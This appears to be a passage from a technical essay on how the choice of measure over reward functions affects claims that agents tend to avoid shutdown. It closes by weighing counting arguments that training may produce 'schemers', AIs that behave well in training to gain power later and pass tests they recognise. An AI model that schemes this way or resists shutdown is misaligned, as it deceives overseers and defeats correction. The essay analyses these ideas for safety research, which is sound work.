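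A third change is less obvious. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with introducing potential-based shaping. It gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds a term to the reward for each move from *s* to *s*′:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

When we add up the discounted extra terms along any path, the potential each step adds cancels the potential the next step subtracts. Only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, where *s*₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the ordering of policies is unchanged.

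For example, let the potential be 1 in every state where the agent is running and 0 in the shutdown state. With γ = 0.9, shaping adds −1 to the reward for the step into shutdown and −0.1 to the reward for every step of staying alive. An agent that lives forever loses 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1, the same as an agent that shuts down immediately, so shaping doesn't favor either one, though it may look as if the designer wanted to punish shutdown. Adding a constant *c* to every reward is the special case in which Φ equals −*c*/(1−γ) everywhere.

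How many reward functions count as equivalent depends on what behaviour we want to preserve. Skalse and colleagues cite a theorem by Skalse and Abate that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and *S*′-redistribution. *S*′-redistribution changes the rewards for individual next states but keeps the expected reward of each action in each state.

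Preserving only the optimal policy allows more changes, such as making a bad action even worse. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, use a formula that covers all the rewards that make a given policy optimal in every state:

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V(s') + A(s,a).$$

Here *V* can be any function of the state, and the terms containing it are shaping terms. *A* measures how much worse an action is than the best one. It is 0 for the action the policy takes and can be any nonpositive number for the others.

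An agent that sometimes takes worse actions reveals more about its reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness. There, the logarithm of each action's probability takes the place of *A*, so only the shaping terms are unknown.

### Counting vectors, preferences and policies

If many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, perhaps we should count each behaviour once. Suppose the kitchen robot first chooses between "off" and "on" and, if it chooses "on", between soup and bread. For simplicity, only the final outcome matters.

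| What gets equal weight | Shutdown | Soup | Bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward vectors, with an independent reward for each outcome | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Preferences over lotteries, with shutdown's reward set to 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Policies | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Two reward vectors give the same preferences over lotteries exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. If we subtract a constant so that shutdown has reward 0 and then scale the vector to length 1, each set of preferences except indifference between all outcomes becomes a point on a circle. A uniform distribution on this circle gives the second row.

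In the last row, shutdown gets 1/2 because a policy specifies an action for every state, including states the robot never reaches. Two of the four policies choose "off", and they differ only in whether the robot would make soup or bake bread if it were on.

Grouping equivalent vectors leaves the probability of shutdown at 1/3 if each group keeps the total probability of its members. The probability changes only when we make the groups equally likely, which requires deciding what counts as a group and, if there are infinitely many groups, how to measure them.

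Lazzati and Metelli were looking for an uninformative prior over rewards. A common choice, which they trace to Ramachandran and Amir (2007), makes all reward vectors with entries between −1 and 1 equally likely. They call this prior biased because it doesn't make all policies equally likely to be optimal. In their example, an agent can stay in one state or move to a second, where it can press either of two buttons and remains there whichever it presses. Each action in each state has its own reward. There are four policies, so each would be optimal with probability 1/4 if all were equally likely. But as γ approaches 1, the policy that stays in the first state, and would press the first button in the second, is optimal with probability 1/6. This policy is optimal only if staying has a higher reward than both buttons (probability 1/3) and the first button has a higher reward than the second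 (probability 1/2).

Their alternative prior gives every deterministic policy the same probability of being optimal. For each policy, they describe the rewards that make it optimal in terms of *V* and *A*, as in the formula above. Converting *V* and *A* into rewards stretches volumes by a factor that depends on the policy, much as converting edge lengths into volumes stretched intervals in the cube factory. They cancel this factor by widening or narrowing the range of *V* for each policy, then apply a uniform distribution to all the rewards within those ranges.

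If all policies are equally likely to be optimal and the agent chooses between "off" and "on", each button is optimal with probability 1/2, however many surviving outcomes lie behind "on". Lazzati and Metelli thus remove, as a bias, the tendency that Turner and colleagues' theorems describe. They also prove that the uniform prior treats all deterministic policies equally on average if the environment's transitions are themselves drawn uniformly at random. The differences between policies arise because a particular environment puts more options behind some actions than behind others, and an account of instrumental convergence should consider this.

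They describe their prior as a mathematical tool for choosing among the reward functions that explain an expert's behaviour, and do not claim that real experts' rewards follow it. The prior depends on the environment and on the assumed link between reward and behaviour, and they note that it may no longer treat policies equally in a new environment. It also needs rewards that can differ between actions. If rewards depend only on the state, and the agent can either stay in one of two states or move to the other, a policy that always alternates is optimal only if the two states have exactly equal rewards, so no distribution with a density gives that policy a positive probability.

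In inverse reinforcement learning, more data can't always correct a poor choice of prior. Reward functions that explain the expert's policy equally well keep the relative weights the prior gave them, however long we watch the expert, but different actions may be optimal under them in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli choose a prior and average the candidate reward functions under it. For an optimal expert, the average, after rescaling, gives a reward of 1 to the action the expert took in each state it visited and 0 to the other actions there. In states the expert never visited, every action gets a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions. Because this reward function depends on the action, it would not be a candidate if rewards could depend only on states.

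### One representative for each class

Another approach keeps one reward function from each class of equivalent ones and measures the set of representatives. Researchers already use such representatives, called canonical forms, to compare reward functions without being misled by shaping or scale.

EPIC, a distance between reward functions that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, removes shaping by averaging. It requires a distribution over states and another over actions. The canonical form is

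$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where *S* and *S*′ are independent random states and *A* is a random action, drawn from those distributions. All reward functions that differ only by shaping have the same canonical form. EPIC then divides this form by its length, which removes the scale, and compares the results.

Suppose the kitchen robot chooses again every morning whether to stay off, make soup, or bake bread, so there is one state with three actions. The terms containing γ then cancel, and the canonical form is each action's reward minus the average reward under the chosen distribution over actions. EPIC also uses this distribution to measure length, weighting each squared reward by its action's probability. We can make all canonical forms of length 1 equally likely in this geometry. If the three actions have equal weight,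 staying off is optimal with probability 1/3. If staying off has weight 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the probability is 0.268, and if it has weight 0.1 and the others 0.45 each, it is 0.403. The weights are meant for comparing reward functions, and nothing in the robot's situation determines them.

Skalse and colleagues developed STARC, a whole family of distances. Each member combines a canonical form that removes both shaping and *S*′-redistribution, a norm (a way of measuring length) and a way of measuring distance. One of their canonical forms uses the value *V*^π of any fixed policy π:

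$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big].$$

For the kitchen robot, this subtracts the average reward that π gets each morning. If π always stays off, a uniform distribution over canonical forms of ordinary length 1 gives "off" a 1/4 probability of being optimal. The probability is 1/3 if π chooses at random and 3/8 if π always makes soup. The classes of equivalent reward functions are the same in all three cases.

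We might try to settle the matter by taking the shortest member of each class. Skalse and colleagues prove that exactly one canonical form does this for ordinary length, and likewise for any version of length that weights the entries. For the robot, ordinary length selects the version that subtracts the plain average, which gives each option 1/3. But different weightings select different representatives. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that for some norms the shortest canonical form may not be unique.

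The choice of norm affects the probability even when the representatives have the same directions. With soup in decilitres, a uniform distribution over weight vectors of ordinary length 1 gave soup a probability of 0.484. If we instead require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1, the vectors form a diamond, and a uniform distribution along its edges gives 0.477. If we require the larger absolute value to be 1, the vectors form a square, and a uniform distribution along its edges gives 0.488.

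A preference for simple rewards has the same problem. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* uses sparsity and rank priors to help choose among the candidate rewards. A sparse reward has few nonzero entries, but which rewards are sparse depends on how they are described. A reward of 1 per litre and 1 per loaf needs two nonzero weights if the features are litres and loaves, but only one if they are dishes and loaves. This isn't a problem if we have reason to think the designers used a particular list of features.

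Skalse and colleagues do give a criterion for a good distance. It should be small exactly when optimizing one reward function instead of the other could cost little, measured as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies. All STARC distances meet this criterion. In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 distances tracked the loss. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with the loss, and the STARC version with the same norms had 0.856. Changing its norms raised the STARC figure to 0.873, whereas one change of norms lowered EPIC's to 0.052. The criterion therefore rules out some choices, and the experiment helps to rank the others. (The ranking depends on how the experimenters generated the environments and rewards, which is another choice of distribution.)

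Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two distances that meet their criterion agree up to constant factors, and they describe their distances as unique in a certain sense. Agreement up to constant factors is enough for comparing reward functions but not for measuring sets of them. In an environment with 10 states and 3 actions, the normalized canonical forms make up a surface of 19 dimensions. If one distance is always between one and two times another, a set's share of that surface could differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, under the two distances. However, a set with zero share under one of these distances has zero share under all of them.

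## Claims that hold for all but a negligible set of reward functions

Claims about all reward functions outside a set of measure zero depend much less on the choice of measure than claims about "most" reward functions. Changing the parametrization can change a probability from 1/3 to 3/5, but it rarely makes a probability of zero positive.

### Null sets and smooth changes of variable

A set of reward vectors is null, or has measure zero, if we can cover it with a list of cubes whose total volume is as small as we like. For example, the vectors that give the cherry and the apple the same reward form the diagonal of a square. We can cover it with *k* small squares of side 1/*k*, and their total area of 1/*k* shrinks to zero as *k* grows. An infinite list of points is also null, because we can cover the first with a cube of volume ε/2, the second with one of volume ε/4, and so on, for a total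 of ε. The same method shows that combining a list of null sets gives another null set. A property holds for "almost all" reward functions if the exceptions form a null set.

Now suppose we describe the rewards by new variables, using a smooth map with a smooth inverse. Null sets stay null:

1. On a suitable bounded region, the map stretches distances by at most a fixed factor *L*.
2. Two points of a cube with side *ℓ* in *d* dimensions are at most *ℓ*√*d* apart, so their images are at most *Lℓ*√*d* apart. The image of the cube therefore fits inside a cube with (*L*√*d*)^*d* times the original volume.
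3. If cubes of total volume ε cover a null set, cubes of total volume (*L*√*d*)^*d* ε cover its image. The factor is fixed (about 42 for three rewards and *L* = 2), and ε can be as small as we like, so the image is null.
4. A list of such regions makes up the whole space, and combining a list of null sets gives a null set.

The last step handles maps such as the logarithm, which stretches distances without limit near zero. We apply the argument to rewards between 1/2 and 1, then between 1/3 and 1, and so on.

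The same claims therefore hold for almost all reward functions whether the uniform distribution is over rewards or over their cubes, but this choice can change which claims hold for most reward functions.

Continuity alone would not be enough to keep negligible sets negligible. The Cantor set is what remains of an interval after we remove its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. It has total length zero, but a continuous, strictly increasing map of the interval onto itself can send it to a set with half the interval's length.

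The new description must also have as many variables as the old one, so a claim about almost all reward functions still holds after a change of scale but may fail when states are split or merged. Suppose a game-over screen can be red or blue. If each colour has its own reward entry, the reward functions that ignore colour form a null set, but if both colours share one entry, every reward function ignores colour.

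### Ties are rare and optimal regions are open

In a finite environment, an option whose discounted visits to the states form the vector **x** has the value **x**·**r** under the reward vector **r**, so two different options **x** and **y** tie exactly when

$$(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y})\cdot\mathbf{r}=0.$$

This equation describes a hyperplane, a flat slice with one dimension fewer than the whole space, and a hyperplane is null for the same reason as the diagonal. With *N* options there are *N*(*N*−1)/2 pairs, so a finite number of hyperplanes contains every tie. Turner and colleagues conclude that almost every reward vector has exactly one best option. (It may still have several optimal policies, if these differ only in states that the agent never reaches.)

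The other general fact concerns options that are strictly best for at least one reward vector. Suppose an option beats every alternative by a margin *m*. The discounted visits of any option add up to 1/(1−γ), so if we change each reward by less than δ, the value of each option changes by less than δ/(1−γ). The option stays best as long as

$$\delta \le \frac{m(1-\gamma)}{2}.$$

With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 1, we can change every reward by less than 0.05 and the option stays strictly best. The region where the option is strictly best is therefore open, meaning it contains a small cube around each of its points.

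A distribution with full support gives positive probability to every open set. Turner and colleagues only need the support to contain some cube, however small, because we can move any reward vector into the cube by shrinking all the rewards by the same factor and adding a constant, and neither change affects which option is best.

Some questions have the same answer whatever scale is used for rewards. For an agent that can stay in either of two places, alternating between them is optimal only when both have the same reward, which has probability zero under every distribution with a density.

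By contrast, neither shutdown nor survival is optimal for all but a negligible set of reward functions. If shutdown has reward 1 and the *n* surviving states have reward 0, shutdown is strictly best, and if a surviving state has the 1 instead, survival is strictly best. Each is therefore optimal on an open region that is not null. For any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, we can also construct a full-support distribution under which shutdown is optimal with probability *p*, by spreading *p* evenly over the part of the cube where shutdown is best and 1 − *p* evenly over the rest. We can therefore use genericity (the study of what holds outside negligible sets) to show that some reward functions favour shutdown and others favour survival, but not to determine which is more likely.

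### Large in one sense and null in another

Mathematicians also call a property "generic" if it holds on a comeagre set, a definition that involves no measure. A set is dense if it has members arbitrarily close to every point, and comeagre, or residual, if it contains the intersection of countably many open dense sets. By the Baire category theorem, every comeagre set in a complete space (one without missing limit points) is dense. Every continuous change of variables with a continuous inverse preserves comeagre sets, so they are even more robust to reparametrization than null sets.

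The two senses agree about ties in a finite environment, because the reward vectors with a unique best option form an open dense set whose complement is null. But they can also contradict each other, and *Prevalence* (Hunt, Sauer and Yorke, 1992) gives several examples. One is the set of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansions have infinitely many positions *n* where the first *n* digits are followed by at least *n* zeros and later by a 1. This set is comeagre, because we can add a long enough run of zeros after any starting digits. If we choose the digits by tossing a coin, however, the required run after position *n* has probability 2^(−*n*). The expected number of positions with such a run is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the probability of infinitely many is zero.

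A property can thus hold for a topologically generic reward and still have probability zero when the ghost's reward is uniform between 0 and 1. Hunt and colleagues give a second example from the study of rotations of a circle, where the parameter values that produce a stable repeating orbit form an open dense set whose total length can be as small as we like. Topological genericity is useful for proving that something exists, or that it exists near every point, but it is a poor guide to how often to expect it.

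### Infinitely many states

If a state includes a robot's exact position, there are infinitely many states, and ordinary volume does not exist on the space of reward functions. To see why, suppose the states form an infinite list and rewards shrink towards zero along it. Let the distance between two reward functions be the largest difference between their rewards at any state. A ball of radius ε around the zero function contains infinitely many separate balls of radius ε/4, each centred on a function that gives one state the reward ε/2 and all others 0.

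If shifting a set doesn't change its volume, all these small balls have the same volume. If the large ball has finite volume, the small ones must have volume zero, because infinitely many of them fit inside it without overlapping. Countably many small balls cover the whole space, so every set then has volume zero.

With infinitely many states, we can still use particular probability distributions, but a change of scale no longer preserves their null sets. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average over the first *N* states approaches 1/2 with probability 1. If the cubes of the rewards are independent and uniform instead, the average approaches 3/4 with probability 1, so the reward functions whose average approaches 1/2 form a null set. With finitely many states, the two distributions have the same null sets.

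Hunt and colleagues define a substitute for null sets that does not require a single measure on the whole space. They call a set shy if some probability distribution, confined to a compact region, gives probability zero to the set and to every shifted copy of it. (In finite dimensions, compact means closed and bounded.) A set is prevalent if its complement is shy. With finitely many states, shy sets are exactly the null sets. In an addendum, they credit Christensen with closely related earlier work.

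We can often prove that a set is shy by using a single line. Suppose two options have different long-run patterns of visits, and choose a function *g* whose average differs between them. For any reward function *f*, the options tie under *f* + *tg* for exactly one value of *t*. A uniform distribution over a segment of the line of multiples of *g* therefore gives ties probability zero wherever we shift it, so the reward functions that make the two options tie form a shy set.

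An environment with infinitely many states can have uncountably many options, too many to combine pair by pair. Jenkinson, Li and colleagues (2025) study a problem of this kind in *Typical Uniqueness in Ergodic Optimization*. A function assigns a number to each state of a moving system, and the goal is to find the long-run pattern of visits with the highest average. Their results allow a state to have several possible next states, which resembles the choice facing a patient agent in an environment without chance. For broad classes of continuous functions, they prove that all the functions with more than one best pattern lie in a countable collection of curved surfaces, each with one dimension fewer than the space of functions.

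Their proof treats the highest achievable average as a function of the reward. This function is convex and has a kink exactly where the best pattern is not unique, just as the larger of two numbers has a kink where they are equal. By known theorems, convex functions have few kinks, so uniqueness is both comeagre and prevalent. Neither property generally implies the other, as Morris notes in *Prevalent uniqueness in ergodic optimisation* (2020), which first established prevalence here.

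Prevalence depends on how we describe the functions, since its definition involves adding them. *Complexities of differentiable dynamical systems* (2019) points out that some spaces of maps have no natural addition, and that changing coordinates need not preserve prevalence. *The concept of null in general spaces and contexts* (2025) also finds prevalence inadequate for nonlinear problems. Addition is easier to defend for reward functions, because an option's value under the sum of two reward functions is the sum of its values under each. Adding two bounded reward functions can exceed the bound, but a version of shyness for convex sets, which *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) uses, would cover this case.

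### Reward functions that people write

People usually write reward functions with a few round numbers, such as 1 for reaching the goal and 0 everywhere else. All vectors with a zero in a given position lie on a hyperplane, so these sparse reward functions form a null set. So do all reward functions that anyone could specify in finitely many symbols, because there are only countably many finite strings of symbols. A theorem about almost all reward functions could therefore be false for every reward function anyone has ever written.

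Ties are common in such sets. Suppose an environment has 100 states: one is shutdown, nine are surviving end states, and 90 are states the agent only passes through. We choose one state at random, give it reward 1, and give the others 0. An agent that maximizes average reward ignores the states it only passes through, so all ten end states tie with probability 0.9. Shutdown is then among the best end states with probability 0.91, and at least one surviving end state is among the best with probability 0.99.

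A small change to the rewards can break these ties in either direction. Adding a tiny independent random amount to each reward makes shutdown optimal with probability about 0.1, as it would be for continuous i.i.d. rewards. Subtracting 0.01 in the surviving end states, to account for running costs, makes shutdown optimal with probability 0.91, while adding 0.01 there lowers the probability to 0.01. Almost any small change would remove the ties, but the agent's behavior would depend on which change we made. Designers may also create an exact tie on purpose, for instance to make an agent indifferent to being shut down.

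### Ranges over a class of distributions

We can report the lowest and highest probability over a class of distributions instead of choosing one distribution. The class of all distributions is too broad to be useful because it includes those that assign probability 1 to a single reward function, which can make the probability of shutdown 0 or 1. Narrower classes are more useful. For example, over all continuous i.i.d. distributions, the probability that staying in one state beats alternating between two others lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

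For shutdown, we can start from any exchangeable distribution without ties, which gives odds of 1 to *n* for shutdown against survival. Now let another distribution weight the reward vectors differently, but never give one vector more than *K* times the relative weight of another. The weighting can multiply the odds by at most *K* or divide them by at most *K*, so

$$\frac{1}{Kn} \;\le\; \frac{P(\text{shutdown is optimal})}{P(\text{survival is optimal})} \;\le\; \frac{K}{n}.$$

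| Surviving states | *K* | Lowest probability of shutdown | Highest probability of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.048 | 0.833 |
| 99 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 99 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.092 |

Survival is guaranteed to be more likely whenever *K* is smaller than *n*. This bound also holds under changes of scale. The relative weight is a ratio of two densities, and a smooth change of variables multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. If we use the same new scale for every state, the starting distribution also stays exchangeable.

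I think that expresses the tendency better than a single probability, because it measures how lopsided the distribution would have to be to reverse the conclusion. But splitting states still changes *n*, and the choice of *K* still needs a justification. Nothing in the environment prevents a laboratory from giving the shutdown state the highest reward in half its agents, which would require a *K* of at least 99 if 99 surviving states were available.

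### Poincaré's roulette wheel

In some physical systems, the choice of distribution hardly matters. The method of arbitrary functions explains why, and *Less is Different* (2011) traces the method to a book Henri Poincaré published in 1896. On a roulette wheel with many narrow arcs, alternately red and black, the speed of the initial push determines where the ball stops. The possible speeds therefore also form narrow strips that alternate between red and black. If the density of speeds is smooth, it is nearly the same in neighbouring strips, so each colour gets about half the probability.

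For example, let speeds range from 0 to 1, with *N* red strips and *N* black strips of equal width, starting with red. A uniform density gives red a probability of exactly 1/2. The density 3*x*², which made dying the likely optimum in Pac-Man, gives

$$P(\text{red}) = \frac12 - \frac{3}{8N}.$$

Suppose a speed lies between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into equal strips of alternating colours. Under a uniform distribution over the cube of the speed, the probability that the speed falls in a strip of the first colour is 0.125 with two strips but 0.4925 with a hundred. Under a uniform distribution over the speed itself, it is 0.5 in both cases. The two distributions therefore disagree about whether the speed is below 1/2, but nearly agree about the colour when there are many strips. This is because a smooth change of variables stretches narrow neighbouring strips by nearly the same factor.

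Poincaré applied the same idea to the small planets, which are spread almost evenly around the zodiac. If a planet starts at longitude *Y* and moves at a constant rate *X*, its longitude at time *t* is *tX* + *Y*, with full turns removed. *On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (2013) states in modern terms his theorem that, if *X* and *Y* have a joint density, the distribution of this longitude approaches the uniform distribution as *t* grows. The theorem needs the density assumption, since a roulette croupier who could repeat exactly the same push would always get the same colour. *Poincaré's Odds* (2012) notes that Poincaré gave no real justification for assuming that the density is continuous.

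The same method cannot determine the probability that shutdown is optimal. Multiplying *X* by a large number spreads the planets evenly around the zodiac. For shutdown, however, the regions to compare are cones of reward vectors, and multiplying every reward by a positive number never moves a reward vector out of its cone. The probability that shutdown is optimal therefore stays the same however large the multiplier is.

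A smooth density can also put most of its probability on one cone. If the three rewards in Pac-Man are independent and normal with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, raising the mean of the ghost's reward by 1 increases the probability that dying is optimal from 1/3 to 0.634.

Hunt and colleagues also define densities for sets that are neither shy nor prevalent. They take a probability distribution on a compact region and find the minimum and maximum probability it gives to shifted copies of a set. The set's lower density is the highest minimum that any such distribution can achieve, and its upper density is the lowest maximum. If strips of width 1 along an endless line are alternately red and not red, a uniform distribution over an interval of length 2 gives red a probability of 1/2 however the strips are shifted, so both densities are 1/2. For the set of reward vectors that favour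 shutdown, the lower density is 0 and the upper density is 1, because adding a large enough constant to the shutdown reward moves any bounded region of vectors entirely into the set, and subtracting one moves it entirely out.

Cones can be narrow in special cases. Suppose reward depends on two features, and the feature totals of 100 endings form the corners of a regular polygon. If shutdown and surviving endings alternate around the polygon, each ending is best for a 3.6-degree range of directions, and any density over directions that varies little within a few degrees gives shutdown a probability of about 1/2. This would require the shutdown endings to be scattered evenly among the surviving ones in the features that determine reward. The kitchen robot's shutdown option, by contrast, is best throughout a single wide wedge of directions.

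Fine alternation could instead come from the process that produces reward functions. If tiny changes in the random starting point of a training run switched the agent between goals that favour shutdown and goals that favour survival, almost any smooth distribution over starting points would give nearly the same odds of each. Those odds would depend on the relative widths of the strips of starting points that lead to each kind of goal. The widths needn't be equal, and we would have to study the training process to find them.

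## From counting reward functions to predicting agents

The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions we can make by permuting its rewards. If one shutdown state and 99 surviving end states all have different rewards, survival is optimal in 99 percent of the orbit. This count weights every permutation equally, but the people who build and train agents may produce some permutations far more often than others. Predicting what the next agent will do therefore also requires knowing how likely each permutation is.

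### How uneven the probabilities can be

If a reward function makes shutdown the unique best choice, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and surviving state *i* makes state *i* the unique best choice instead. With *n* surviving states, there are *n* such swaps. No two swaps produce the same reward function, even from different starting functions, because exchanging the rewards of shutdown and the best surviving state always recovers the original.

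Now suppose that swap *i* never divides a reward function's probability by more than *c*<sub>i</sub>. A reward function that favours shutdown and has probability *p* then has *n* counterparts that favour survival, with probabilities of at least *p*/*c*<sub>1</sub>, *p*/*c*<sub>2</sub> and so on. Adding these up over all the reward functions that favour shutdown gives

$$\frac{P(\text{survival is optimal})}{P(\text{shutdown is optimal})} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c_1}+\frac{1}{c_2}+\dots+\frac{1}{c_n},$$

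which is *n*/*c* if every swap has the same factor *c*. The same argument works for densities, since a swap doesn't change volumes.

With nine surviving states and *c* = 3, the odds for survival are at least 3 to 1, a probability of at least 3/4. With *c* = 90, the guaranteed odds are only 1 to 10, and we can no longer tell from the count which outcome is more likely. This bound resembles the earlier one with *K*, but each swap can have its own factor. If one swap halves the probability and the other eight divide it by 1,000, the sum is 0.508. The one plausible alternative contributes 0.5 of that, and the eight far-fetched ones together add only 0.008.

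### Why more options don't help under a simplicity prior

Perhaps simple goals are more likely than complicated ones. A simplicity prior formalizes this idea by giving each reward function the probability that a random computer program computes it, where a coin toss decides each bit of the program. If a 20-bit program computes the function, this probability is at least 2<sup>−20</sup>, or about one in a million. No program may be the beginning of another, since we need to know where each one ends.

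We can turn any program for a reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours survival by putting a description of a swap in front of it. If the description of swap *i* takes *ℓ*<sub>i</sub> bits and the general instructions for carrying out swaps take *a* bits, then *c*<sub>i</sub> is at most 2<sup>*a*+*ℓ*<sub>i</sub></sup>. The guaranteed odds for survival become

$$2^{-a}\left(2^{-\ell_1}+2^{-\ell_2}+\dots+2^{-\ell_n}\right).$$

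More surviving states allow more swaps, but telling more swaps apart takes longer descriptions, which keeps the sum in brackets from exceeding 1. A sequence of fair coin tosses begins with the description of swap *i* with probability 2<sup>−*ℓ*<sub>i</sub></sup>. It can begin with at most one description, because no description is the beginning of another, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality. For example, we can label 1,024 swaps with 10 bits each, and 1,024 times 2<sup>−10</sup> is 1.

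In an online discussion of the theorems, one participant argued that each reward function that avoids power has *N* permuted versions that seek it, all only slightly more complex. The participant withdrew the claim after a reader pointed out that picking out one of *N* permutations takes about log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. Turner had also treated the overhead *a* as the same for every environment, but he later corrected this because a program that searches for a suitable permutation needs a description of the environment. The reader expected this description to take far more than 100 bits even for a very simple environment, which would bring the guaranteed odds below 2<sup>−100</sup>.

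The same trick works in the other direction. Leaving ties aside, any program for a reward function that favours survival becomes a program for one that favours shutdown if we put the instruction "exchange the rewards of shutdown and the best surviving state" in front of it. If the instruction takes *b* bits, the probability of shutdown is at least 2<sup>−*b*</sup> times that of survival. With i.i.d. rewards, the probability that shutdown is optimal falls towards zero as *n* grows, but under a simplicity prior it doesn't, provided that *b* stays bounded.

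Whether simple goals favour shutdown depends on the language chosen for the simplicity prior, so none of this shows that they do. A language with a shorter name for shutdown gives shutdown a larger share of the probability. Suppose that every likely reward function rewards a single end state, and that its probability halves with each extra bit in that state's name. If shutdown and 1,023 surviving states all have 10-bit names, the odds for survival are 1,023 to 1. If shutdown has a one-bit name and 1,024 surviving states have 11-bit names, the odds are even.

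### Values an agent could easily have had

Thorstad objects to inferring anything about an agent from permuted versions of its values. His example has eight states: shutdown, the starting state, and three states in each of the two rooms from his Dreamland argument. An agent values shutdown at 3, the start at 0, the left room's states at 0, 2 and 2, and the right room's at 0, 1 and 1, so it chooses to shut down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s makes the agent go right, and swapping it with one of the 2s makes it go left. Shutdown is the unique best choice for a patient agent in only 19 percent of all possible arrangements of the eight values.

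But the agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad thinks the most natural way to read Turner and colleagues' result as a warning is that such an agent is lucky to favour shutdown, because slightly different design or training could easily have given it one of the other arrangements. He doubts this. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had these values the other way round. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 triples the number of swaps that favour a crime but hardly makes this person more likely to commit one.

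Thorstad thinks that *c* in the bound is very large. If a person's upbringing makes each swap a million times less likely, then going from one possible crime to three raises the guaranteed odds of a crime from one in a million to three in a million. That seems right about the old lady. For artificial agents, Thorstad also relies on the claim that even imperfect training data and an imperfect capacity for moral learning would keep a superintelligent agent away from the harmful arrangements. This claim is about training, and the theorems neither support nor undermine it. Turner and colleagues also accept that designers choose some permutations more often than others, so the remaining dispute is about how much more often.

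### A counting argument that fails

Researchers also count goals when they argue about what neural networks learn. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* considers whether training could produce a "schemer", an AI that behaves well during training because this will help it gain power later. Many goals could motivate a schemer, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward. In this sense, schemers outnumber non-schemers among the models that do well in training, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

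Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. Far more of the functions that fit a network's training data fail on other data than generalize to it. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce networks that overfit, doing well only on the examples they have seen.

Belrose and Pope discuss a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999 and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> functions give the right answer to all 992 training problems. They say the share of these functions with more than 50 percent accuracy on new problems is too small to compute with standard software. A simple bound puts it below one in 10<sup>184,000,000</sup>, yet the trained networks generalize.

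Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope show this with an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do so. These networks had near-perfect accuracy on the training data but less than 53 percent on the test data, where guessing would give 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent, even though such bad networks lay close to the path it took. The training method evidently doesn't pick uniformly from the functions that fit the data.

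Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference. They consider a proposal by the philosopher Michael Huemer to apply the principle only to variables that explain the others. For example, after learning that a dial sets the width of the cutter in the cube factory, one might assume a uniform distribution over edge length. If an AI stored its goal separately, and that goal explained everything it did, one could apply the principle to goals without applying it to behaviours, which would distinguish the argument about schemers from the parody.

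Belrose and Pope reject this picture of AI systems. Suppose a hospital's software uses a language model to propose many plans for an operation and a classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Although the software's goal seems to be avoiding lawsuits, with enough proposals it would probably pick a plan that exploits the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. They conclude that even an objective written into a system may be a poor guide to what the system pursues, in which case a distribution over such objectives wouldn't predict its behaviour.

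### What defenders of counting can say

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he finds a "hazy" version of his argument more compelling. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think that training avoids them all. He admits that this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope reply that a hazy argument for overfitting once seemed equally good, and that experiments have since refuted its conclusion.

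However, those experiments are weaker evidence about schemers than about overfitting. We know that networks generalize because we can test them on new problems, and an overfitted network fails the test. A capable schemer would pass any test that it recognized as one. The parody therefore shows that we can't infer "training will probably produce a schemer" from "there are more schemers", but it doesn't show that schemers are rare. Someone with no other evidence could still reasonably assign some probability to training producing a schemer, though they couldn't determine how much by counting.

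Evan Hubinger, another researcher who has argued that such deception is likely, agreed that counting functions is invalid. He said that in his own arguments he had always counted settings of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, or used a simplicity prior over strings of bits. Counting parameter settings is a much less arbitrary choice of measure, because engineers choose the initial parameters at random from a distribution they know. A function that many settings implement is then plausibly easier for training to find, and Turner mentions some evidence for this. But Turner objects that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to say what share of it leads to scheming, and Hubinger agrees.

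### Are friendly goals rare under every description?

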